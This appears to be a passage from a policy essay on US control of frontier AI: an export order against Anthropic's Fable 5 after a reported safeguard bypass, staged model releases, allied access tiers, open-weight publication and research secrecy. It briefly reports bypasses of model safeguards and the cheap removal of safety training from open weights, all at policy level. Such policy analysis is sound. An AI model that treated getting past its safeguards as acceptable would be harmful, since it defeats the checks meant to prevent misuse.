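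Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

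Anthropic argued that no developer's safeguards are perfect, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had days earlier called for such a power, with protections against political favouritism.

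In both accounts, someone got past a safeguard and Anthropic kept Fable 5 available until the order arrived. The accounts differ on how much the bypass mattered. It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix a problem, as Sacks says, or disputed that there was an urgent one.

The best public evidence on the first point comes from tests that Anthropic ran after the order. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

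Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government's own evaluation would be the natural check on it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model.

Independent experts mostly supported Anthropic on the narrow technical question of whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything unique. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the order, according to Baran. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), security experts argued that the model's abilities were not unique because AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year".

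Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported a different and potentially much stronger reason for the order: officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could use the model directly or try to distil it. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass, and that the company blocks use of its products from China. The suspicion isn't far-fetched, since unauthorised outsiders had reached an earlier version of Mythos in April, but that incident is not evidence that a Chinese group gained access.

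The motive for the June order is also in dispute. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that cutting ties with Anthropic had been right. Sacks denied any connection between the two. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. That might suggest retaliation, or it might only mean that nobody had brought officials a comparable report about those models.

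### Two tests for control

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests for deciding when a model needs control. Under the incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model would let an adversary do materially more than it already can with other tools. Under the capability test, any sensitive capability is enough, even if many other models have it.

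A new model might be able to find a type of flaw in banking software that three unrestricted models can already find. The incremental-risk test would give no reason to control the new model. The capability test would cover it and, if officials applied the test evenly, the other three as well. The 2025 rule used incremental reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

The argument for the incremental-risk test is that restricting something already widely available greatly harms American companies and their allies while denying an adversary very little. The argument for the capability test is that officials may need months to establish that a capability is new, and by then it may have spread too far to recall.

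The time argument is strongest for weights, because a government can still cut off hosted access if a model proves dangerous. A cutoff won't undo an attack or distillation that has already happened, so supporters of licensing hosted access have to show that serious harm is likely before anyone would notice it and switch the model off. That is at least possible with a model that finds software flaws quickly.

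Mythos 5 is the easier of the two models to judge. Anthropic says it can do things no other model can, so it meets the incremental-risk test for some form of control. Anthropic had already limited it to chosen partners, and the dispute was mainly about whether the company or the government should choose them.

The result of the incremental-risk test for Fable 5 depends on which capability is compared with the alternatives. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 added nothing if the comparison uses what Amazon's researchers obtained. But a better bypass might release the capability of Mythos 5, and the incremental-risk test favours controlling that. Sacks was in effect making this second comparison. His worry is reasonable, but it requires some evidence that a broad bypass was likely, and the testers had not found one. On the public evidence, the incremental-risk test did not justify restricting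 Fable 5 in June.

Both models clearly qualify under the capability test, but so do GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which the government left alone. The order is therefore hard to explain by either test, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the capability was unique to one developer or model, and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what criteria a company would have to meet to have such a restriction removed.

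Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability test because it is easier to apply. They need only examine the model under review, whereas an incremental-risk judgement requires current knowledge of every comparable model, including foreign and open ones. CAISI already tests frontier models before release, but no published standard specifies which results lead to which restrictions.

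Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for ranking bypasses by severity. The ranking would depend on how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is a version of the incremental-risk test. The second addresses Sacks's concern, since a bypass that helps with many kinds of attack comes closer to releasing the full abilities of Mythos 5.

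Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. Developers could then check a model against the thresholds before releasing it.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a new series of models, GPT-5.6, but did not release them to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations.

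The request came after the White House's cyber and science offices raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which cites The Information. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models.

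It isn't entirely clear who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear the customers, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback.

OpenAI said the most capable of the models, Sol, was competitive with an earlier preview of Mythos on one test of cyber abilities. But in tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol fell below the "Critical" cyber-risk threshold in its own safety framework. The government still wanted a slower release. OpenAI agreed as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary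 users and from people defending computer systems.

A delay before release is much less disruptive for customers than what happened to Anthropic's models, because it doesn't take away a product they have already built into their business. A staged release also lets defenders find and fix some flaws before attackers get the same model, which helps whether or not any of the attackers are foreign.

The weakness is that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in a limited sense. The June executive order on AI had set up a voluntary review, but companies deciding whether to take part now knew what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that the Anthropic order turned voluntary review into required oversight.

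Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who described it as "a backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company can't easily show that officials who dislike it have treated it unfairly. A supporter of licensing could accept this objection to licensing by private request and ask for a proper law.

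### Different versions for different allies

The order of 12 June treated a British hospital the same way as a Chinese intelligence agency. An alternative is to give countries different levels of access, as the 2025 rule did for chips and weights. *Chicago Policy Review* predicts that the United States will go further and offer different versions of the same hosted model. A close ally might get nearly everything after a short delay, while a less trusted partner might get a weaker version with closer monitoring and less warning before losing access.

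Arms exports are a rough precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself and sold allies a more restricted version. But a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, while the provider of a hosted model can change what the model does or turn it off at any time.

The best defence of tiers is that the alternatives are worse. If American companies sold their strongest models to everyone, rivals could use and distil them. If the companies sold those models only at home, they would lose foreign revenue that helps pay for the next generation, and other countries would have less reason to build on American technology. Tiers let companies sell models below the frontier widely and restrict only the few that pose the greatest risk. Allies also get more access than they did under the June order.

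Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States agree on terms of access with its allies in advance. An agreement would set out what determines a country's level of access, when the United States can restrict it, and how the country is protected against sudden withdrawal. The United States could withdraw access only in an emergency. The agreement would treat hosted access separately from transfers of weights. In return for better access, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers.

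The main objection is that allies will hedge if Washington can revoke their access. A government that has built its hospitals, banks or cyber defences around an American model has to plan for losing it. It may reluctantly pay for a weaker model of its own or keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. These precautions look more sensible each time Washington withdraws access.

Events in June gave allies some reason to think this way. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still in talks with the government about access for its international partners. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

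Allies may find it hard to hedge, however. Europe has money, industry and good universities, but *Chicago Policy Review* argues that it lacks the cheap energy, unified capital market and large cloud companies needed to keep financing frontier models. It also argues that relying on China would make Europe more dependent, in a way that was harder to escape. On this view, most allies will accept tiers for now because their other options are poor. But that depends on American models staying well ahead, and the lead would matter less to an ally that expected to lose access at a bad moment.

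An agreement in advance would help only if allies believed it. The United States would presumably decide for itself what counts as an emergency, and when Commerce lifted the June order, it kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed. Allies would have more protection if Washington had to give notice, explain its reasons and leave existing services running for a fixed period. But these promises would also limit how quickly it could act against a real threat, and revocable access was meant to let it act quickly.

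## The case for spreading models widely

Chip controls and model licences both limit who abroad can use American AI. Supporters of wide adoption think the leading country will be the one whose models everyone else builds on. Foreign users pay for the next generation of models and adapt their own software to the supplier's, and their reliance gives the supplier's government some influence.

If a Brazilian bank builds its fraud checks on an American model, its engineers learn the model's quirks, write software around it and test their systems against it. Moving to a Chinese model would mean redoing much of that work, so the bank will probably choose the next version of the American one. If thousands of firms do the same, American developers have a steady income, and Brazilian universities and software companies start to treat American practice as the standard.

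### Who makes the argument

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration proposed exporting hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argued that failing to meet those countries' demand for AI would be "an unforced error", because they would turn to America's rivals.

The administration also backed open-weight models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to one. The administration thought open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

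In the same document, the administration asked for tighter enforcement of chip controls and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. The two goals are compatible for hardware, since a government can ship chips to allies and refuse them to adversaries. They conflict for open weights, because the administration wanted to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but a rival can download a published model for free. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried about this at the time.

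The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave advocates of wide adoption a new example. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that cutting off a service overnight shows every foreign customer that depending on American AI is risky. They compare AI to electricity, which benefits a country when it spreads safely through its industries. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

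Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to the order. That can only be partly true, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train. More likely, Z.ai already had the model ready and the order gave the company a better way to sell it.

They also doubt that any country can keep an AI windfall for itself, because competition and free models will spread the gains to other countries. If they are right, the revenue argument for adoption is much weaker, and the case has to rely on standards and influence. They do not think a country needs light regulation at home to export widely. They note that by the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the filing that China requires before a public launch.

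Some supporters of chip sales to China also claim that selling keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser give a good reason to doubt this. When Washington approved limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, to steer demand towards Chinese ones, which shows that a government that fears dependence can refuse the product.

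### The programme to export American AI

A July 2025 executive order turned the export part of the Action Plan into a programme. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commerce Department launched it that October to promote "full-stack" packages of chips, servers, models, data systems, security software and cloud services. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, groups of companies propose packages, and US officials present the chosen ones to foreign buyers. The Action Plan also called for federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank to help arrange the deals.

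Companies had submitted 78 applications when the call closed at the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That is good evidence that American firms want help selling, but we can infer little from it about how many governments want to buy.

The programme can also conflict with export licensing, which another part of the same department runs. Under the November rule, for example, the advanced chips in a package need a licence if they go to an Indonesian-owned data centre, but only a report if the owner is American. The two policies therefore conflict least when Americans own the equipment, but the buyer then has the least control over it.

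### Selling access or publishing weights

Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models kept "open to the world". A developer could do that by selling hosted access in every country or by publishing the weights. These options have very different consequences for control.

Suppose a developer learns that a model it launched two months ago can help amateurs break into hospital networks. If the model is hosted, the developer can block those requests, search its logs for past ones and close the accounts that made them. If it published the weights, it can only offer a repaired version, and attackers will keep using the original even as careful users switch. The developer also has no logs from other people's machines, so it may not learn of an attack until a hospital discovers it.

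A foreign government may prefer published weights for the same reason, since Washington can't switch off a file that others have already downloaded. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that, after the Anthropic order, former Commerce official Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin.

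Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to earn revenue from the model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. Hedlin wants the government to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set performance and safety standards. Leading closed laboratories could also sell "distillation rights", permission to train open models on their outputs. The size of the proposed subsidy suggests that developers could not fund the next generation of open models through adoption alone.

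Chip makers and open-model developers make their case in Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. More than 200 companies and organisations have signed it, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Meta and the French developer Mistral. They argue that America will win by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that cheap models that customers can adapt will spread further than expensive ones. They cite open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, as a precedent.

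Many signers have a commercial interest in this. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. A company that sells chips or rents out servers gains when models are free, because customers have more to spend on running them. But this interest doesn't explain every signature. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI joined later, as did Google, although both sell closed models. Anthropic is not among the signers.

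The signers tell customers that open weights prevent lock-in and tell the government that open weights extend American leadership. These promises are in tension, because a customer who can easily leave an American model can switch to a Chinese one. Any lasting advantage would have to come from something harder to replace, such as the chips on which the model runs best or the software tools around it.

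### The case for withholding dangerous weights

The best case against publishing models applies only to those above some threshold of danger, where a mistaken release can't be undone. Publishing models below that threshold can bring the benefits that supporters of openness describe, at little risk.

A developer can't take back a dangerous model once it is published, so it can make sense to wait for better evidence even if the danger is unlikely. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer can publish it six months later, having lost six months of adoption. Microsoft and the other signers concede that modified versions of a released model are difficult to trace or reverse.

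Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are published. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Some safeguards are separate from the model and can simply be left out. Anyone who had Fable 5's weights could run it without its classifiers, so publishing it would have been much the same as publishing Mythos 5.

If an American laboratory published the weights of a frontier model, its Chinese rivals would also get the model's full capability for free, even though chip controls are meant to prevent them from training such a model themselves. Distilling a hosted model gives them only part of that capability, and the provider may close their accounts.

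Licence terms are unlikely to stop a foreign army from using an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The episode is weak evidence of a military advantage, because the model was small and already dated, but it is better evidence that Meta could not enforce its terms.

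### The marginal-risk reply

Advocates of publication answer that a release is dangerous only if it adds to the risk from models already available. They call this added danger *marginal risk*, applying the incremental-risk test to publication. If anyone can already download a comparable Chinese model, they argue, withholding an American one loses users for almost no benefit.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, took this approach in a July 2024 report, which examined the risks open weights add to those from closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

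Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, described the report as far more positive about openness than earlier policy, but with limited power to set the agenda. A year later, the Action Plan gave the same agency the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The marginal-risk reply works well for models behind the frontier but badly for the first downloadable model that can do something dangerous, because attackers have nothing comparable to use instead. This is a problem for the adoption camp, which wants America to have the leading open models. The more it succeeds, the less American developers can say that someone else has already released the same capability.

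Small additions to risk also accumulate. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, and each new open model raises that by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say its own release changed little, but after ten releases the chance is 6%.

A closed model may refuse a dangerous request even if it has the same underlying abilities as an open one, so its existence doesn't show that attackers already have access to those abilities. A published model can also become more dangerous after release, as users train it further and connect it to better tools.

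Microsoft and the other signers add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This argument is strongest for organisations that can't send details of their networks to an outside company. Many others could use a hosted model, and a provider can give defenders access before the general public gets it. But the June order showed that defenders can lose a hosted model overnight, which is a good reason to have one they can run themselves.

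Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would make the world less safe, because Chinese models would spread anyway and might be more dangerous. American researchers could instead develop ways to remove dangerous capabilities before publication and build guardrails that users can't easily strip out. Hedlin also thinks a safety agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had frontier open models, since each would accept comparable limits. Without such models of its own, Washington could appear to be trying to cripple China's industry.

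The research proposal is the more important of these because it directly addresses the irreversibility of releasing weights. Release would be much safer if a model never had a dangerous ability and users could not cheaply train it in. Until methods for ensuring this are reliable, American leadership in open models doesn't by itself make the models safe.

### Delay, size and testing

Developers have tried several compromises between publishing a frontier model at once and withholding it for good.

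One option is to delay a model's release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its day, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse such as fake news. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had published a replica.

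Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare, and the marginal risk of release falls as other models catch up. In the meantime, the developer can sell hosted access and learn how people misuse the model. But delay also reduces adoption. Hedlin cites a British government estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If an American developer waits until that gap closes, foreign customers may already be using an equally capable Chinese model.

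Another compromise is to publish only smaller models. Meta's Muse Glimmer is an open model small enough to run on a personal device. Google publishes its small Gemma models while keeping the larger Gemini ones closed. Foreign developers still get an American model to build on, and the company keeps its most capable models on its own servers.

But a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, because better training keeps making small models more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched Fable 5 on the exploit that Amazon reported.

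A developer can also make release depend on testing. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. Even then, the model fell short of the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also compared it with existing open models and judged that the model added little to what was already available.

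This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. Its value still depends on how well the testers imitate an attacker. A state with more money and several years to work on the model might get further, and OpenAI had an interest in a result that would let it publish.

### American policy in late 2026

The United States still requires no licence to publish weights, and the Action Plan left developers to decide whether to publish them. The Energy Department promotes open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. The White House has been less consistent in treating them as strategic. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-weight AI is missing from the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies.

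Executive Order 14409 could have brought open models into government testing before release, but the version of the voluntary framework that companies saw in August defined a covered frontier model as closed-source, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them after release the way a developer can withdraw a closed model.

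Fortune (2026) noted that the exclusion also left out the Chinese releases that most worry Washington, though Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for American testing. American open-weight companies didn't know whether they could submit a model. Nine days after the Axios report, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration still had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

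Officials have argued more openly about foreign open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several earlier attempts to restrict Chinese models. One proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these proposals.

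The idea returned after Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks opposed a ban and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports, citing the New York Times, that senior officials considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected.

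In July the administration settled on a narrower position. It defended open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This position would let it punish one company without restricting every open model. Sanctions could discourage American businesses from using Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

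## The case for secrecy at home

Chip controls, model licences and limits on publication all lose much of their value if a rival can copy a model's weights from an American server or hire the engineer who knows how to train it. Export rules help a little, since a laboratory may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee. But they don't make the laboratory guard its servers against a foreign intelligence service, and they don't stop an American researcher from publishing a valuable method. Supporters of secrecy want the government to require that protection and block such publications.

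### The argument from leaks

The best-known version of the argument is in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive by about 2027. He predicted that without much better security, American laboratories would leak the key methods for building it to China within 12 to 24 months.

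He wanted to protect both the weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that go into training a model. Stolen weights matter most once a model is very powerful. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, because China could use it to automate its own research and catch up almost at once. Algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, because a laboratory discovers them well before it finishes the model.

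On Aschenbrenner's estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. He guessed that chip controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. A year's lead in methods would therefore be worth about as much as the chip controls, and the two advantages multiply. For the same money, a Chinese laboratory would have this share of an American one's effective computing power:

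With chip controls alone: 1/3 ≈ 0.33

With chip controls and methods a year behind: 1/3 × 1/3.2 ≈ 0.10

If it stole the methods, it would move from the second figure to the first. The chip controls would still work, but the United States would have lost another advantage of the same size.

This depends on how far ahead American methods are. A six-month lead would give only about a 1.8-fold advantage. Hedlin cites a similar gap, four to seven months, between open and closed models in cyber capabilities, and some of it presumably comes from the open models' developers having fewer chips. Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is small because the secrets have already leaked. But outsiders can't easily tell leaks from independent discoveries by rivals, and secrecy helps only against leaks.

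Security also slows research, and a laboratory that accepted a 10% slowdown by itself might fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner saw this as a reason to require security of every American laboratory. He argued that the country would keep most of its lead if they all worked at 90% of full speed and kept their secrets, but would have no lead if they worked at full speed and everything was stolen. This comparison is a bit too favourable to secrecy, because real security would stop only some thefts, and the 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured. He also thought that a lead of a year or two would leave time to make a powerful system safe, while a lead of a month or two would not.

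Aschenbrenner thought laboratories could resist ordinary industrial espionage by copying quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, so the laboratory can vet and monitor them. A determined state would be much harder to stop. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights even if a private laboratory ran a crash security programme, and that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance of theft below 10%.

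### What would become secret

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, offers a more selective plan. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, and he doubts that AI needs a full Manhattan Project. He would match the amount of secrecy to the risk:

| Risk | What becomes secret | What the developer must do |
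|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Nothing | Make minimal public disclosures |
| **Intermediate** | Especially sensitive assets, such as weights, new algorithms and architectures | Run safety evaluations and meet transparency rules |
| **High** | Whole models and the methods for building them | Use secure data centres that the government audits, and employ cleared staff with continuing security training |

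A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would decide which models the secrecy rules cover. It would consider whether a model can make decisions on its own, plan strategically, keep to its goals when someone tries to change them, and serve both military and civilian purposes. The government would help pay for the security, and most AI developers would stay unregulated.

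These criteria are harder to apply than they look. Developers now advertise their commercial agents as able to plan and act without supervision, so a strict reading could put a product with millions of users in the top tier, while a loose one might leave the tier empty.

Test results are another candidate for secrecy. A detailed report on which kinds of software a model can break into would show a foreign spy whether the model is worth stealing, and a report on how its safeguards fail would help people get past them. But customers, outside researchers and legislators rely on test results to judge whether a model is safe. Under Arnold's middle tier, officials would have to decide which results to disclose and which to protect.

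A laboratory in the top tier would resemble a weapons contractor. Its researchers would need security clearances, which the United States normally grants only to citizens, so many of the foreign nationals who now do this work would need an exception or have to change jobs. Aschenbrenner would have all research staff work in a SCIF, a secure room or building that the government has approved for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and have the same physical protection as a military base. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar agency would regularly test security by trying to break in. Researchers would need government approval to publish a paper or discuss their work with a friend at another company.

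Every data centre that answers customers' requests holds a copy of the model's weights, so guarding the training site alone isn't enough. Aschenbrenner would protect these data centres just as heavily. That is hard to reconcile with selling hosted access, since a data centre with no outside connection can't serve a bank in Brazil. The government could permit a narrow, closely monitored link and let the laboratory sell the model's answers, but rivals could then keep distilling the model, and a laboratory that closed off that route too would lose most of its customers.

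### Classified research and licensed release

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies. The first would require developers to get a licensing agency's approval before training a frontier model, publishing its weights or offering hosted access to it. The second would let designated agencies classify AI research, including research done outside the government, and scientists could publish classified research only after the government declassified it. Mark and Scher call both policies sound but don't argue for prioritizing them.

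Licensing and classification each cover a gap in the other. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Under licensing alone, the agency could stop the laboratory from releasing the model, but the laboratory could still publish the method, and a rival abroad could use it to build its own. The method would stay secret if the government classified only the research, but the laboratory could then post the finished weights.

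The historical model for secrecy is nuclear physics around 1940. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, persuaded colleagues to hold back results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

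This is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But the physicists were few and acted voluntarily. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at AI laboratories had access to the most important secrets in 2024. Mark and Scher also note that the basic science behind the bomb was already public and that building it took infrastructure as well as discovery, which supports controlling chips as much as controlling papers.

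### What existing law can reach

American law gives the government no general power to classify private AI research. Three existing powers each cover part of it, but Congress would have to pass a new law to create the scheme that Mark and Scher describe, and the courts would have to accept the scheme's limits on free speech.

The first power is ordinary classification, which applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government can therefore classify a private laboratory's work most easily under a contract. If the Defense Department pays a laboratory to train a model for cyber operations, it can classify the training method, the weights and the test results. If the laboratory had already developed a method with its own money, officials would have to buy the rights to it or make secrecy a condition of future contracts, and the laboratory could refuse.

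The second is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which doesn't have this limit. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that certain information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates it, even a student who has never seen a secret document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the work.

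The Act can cover even a new combination of public facts. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to temporarily block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, although its writer had used no classified documents. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time. A language model trained on most of the public literature on physics might produce a similar explanation.

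Zhang and Henderson think a model's answer could be Restricted Data if it contained instructions for building a nuclear weapon. If the model's weights were open, the weights file itself might also be Restricted Data, because anyone could retrieve the information from it and the developer could not reliably filter its output. If the model were hosted, filters might limit the problem to its answers. The Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer it suspected, and the attorney general could ask a court to block a release in advance.

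Criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Some developers have publicly warned that their models may soon help people build nuclear weapons. These warnings would make it harder for those developers to argue that they had no reason to expect harm.

This power is strong, but it applies only to nuclear weapons data. It does not cover a better way to train coding models or a model's ability to break into a bank.

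The third power is the secrecy order on a patent application, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Defence agencies review applications on sensitive subjects. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An order can bind an inventor who never took government money, though the inventor can ask for compensation. In 1978 the NSA obtained an order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

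The weakness of secrecy orders for AI is that they depend on patent applications, which nobody has to file. A laboratory can keep a training method as a trade secret, and developers don't patent their weights. The orders therefore mostly reach inventions whose owners were willing to disclose them. If the laboratory has already posted a paper about the method, an order comes too late to keep it secret.

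### The choice the United States made in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, the United States debated the same choice about university research that might help the Soviet Union. Officials believed Soviet scientists were collecting useful military technology from American laboratories and conferences. In August 1982, the Defense Department had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it opened.

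A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, reported the following month. The Corson report accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. Most came from sources such as espionage and equipment sales. The panel preferred to stay ahead by doing better research, which openness helps, and called this approach "security by accomplishment."

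The panel wanted to leave most university research unrestricted and to classify the small part with clear military importance. It also identified a grey area between them, where limited controls might make sense if research met four conditions:

- The field was moving quickly, with little time between discovery and use.
- The research had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
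- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

Frontier training methods arguably meet the first three but fit the fourth less well, because Chinese laboratories make many of the same advances and publish some of them. For federally funded work in the grey area, the panel suggested that researchers could send a manuscript to the funding agency and a journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university could publish anyway.

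President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, was simpler. Under it, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of such research at federally funded universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Agencies had to consider whether to classify research before funding it, and could not restrict unclassified research unless a statute allowed it.

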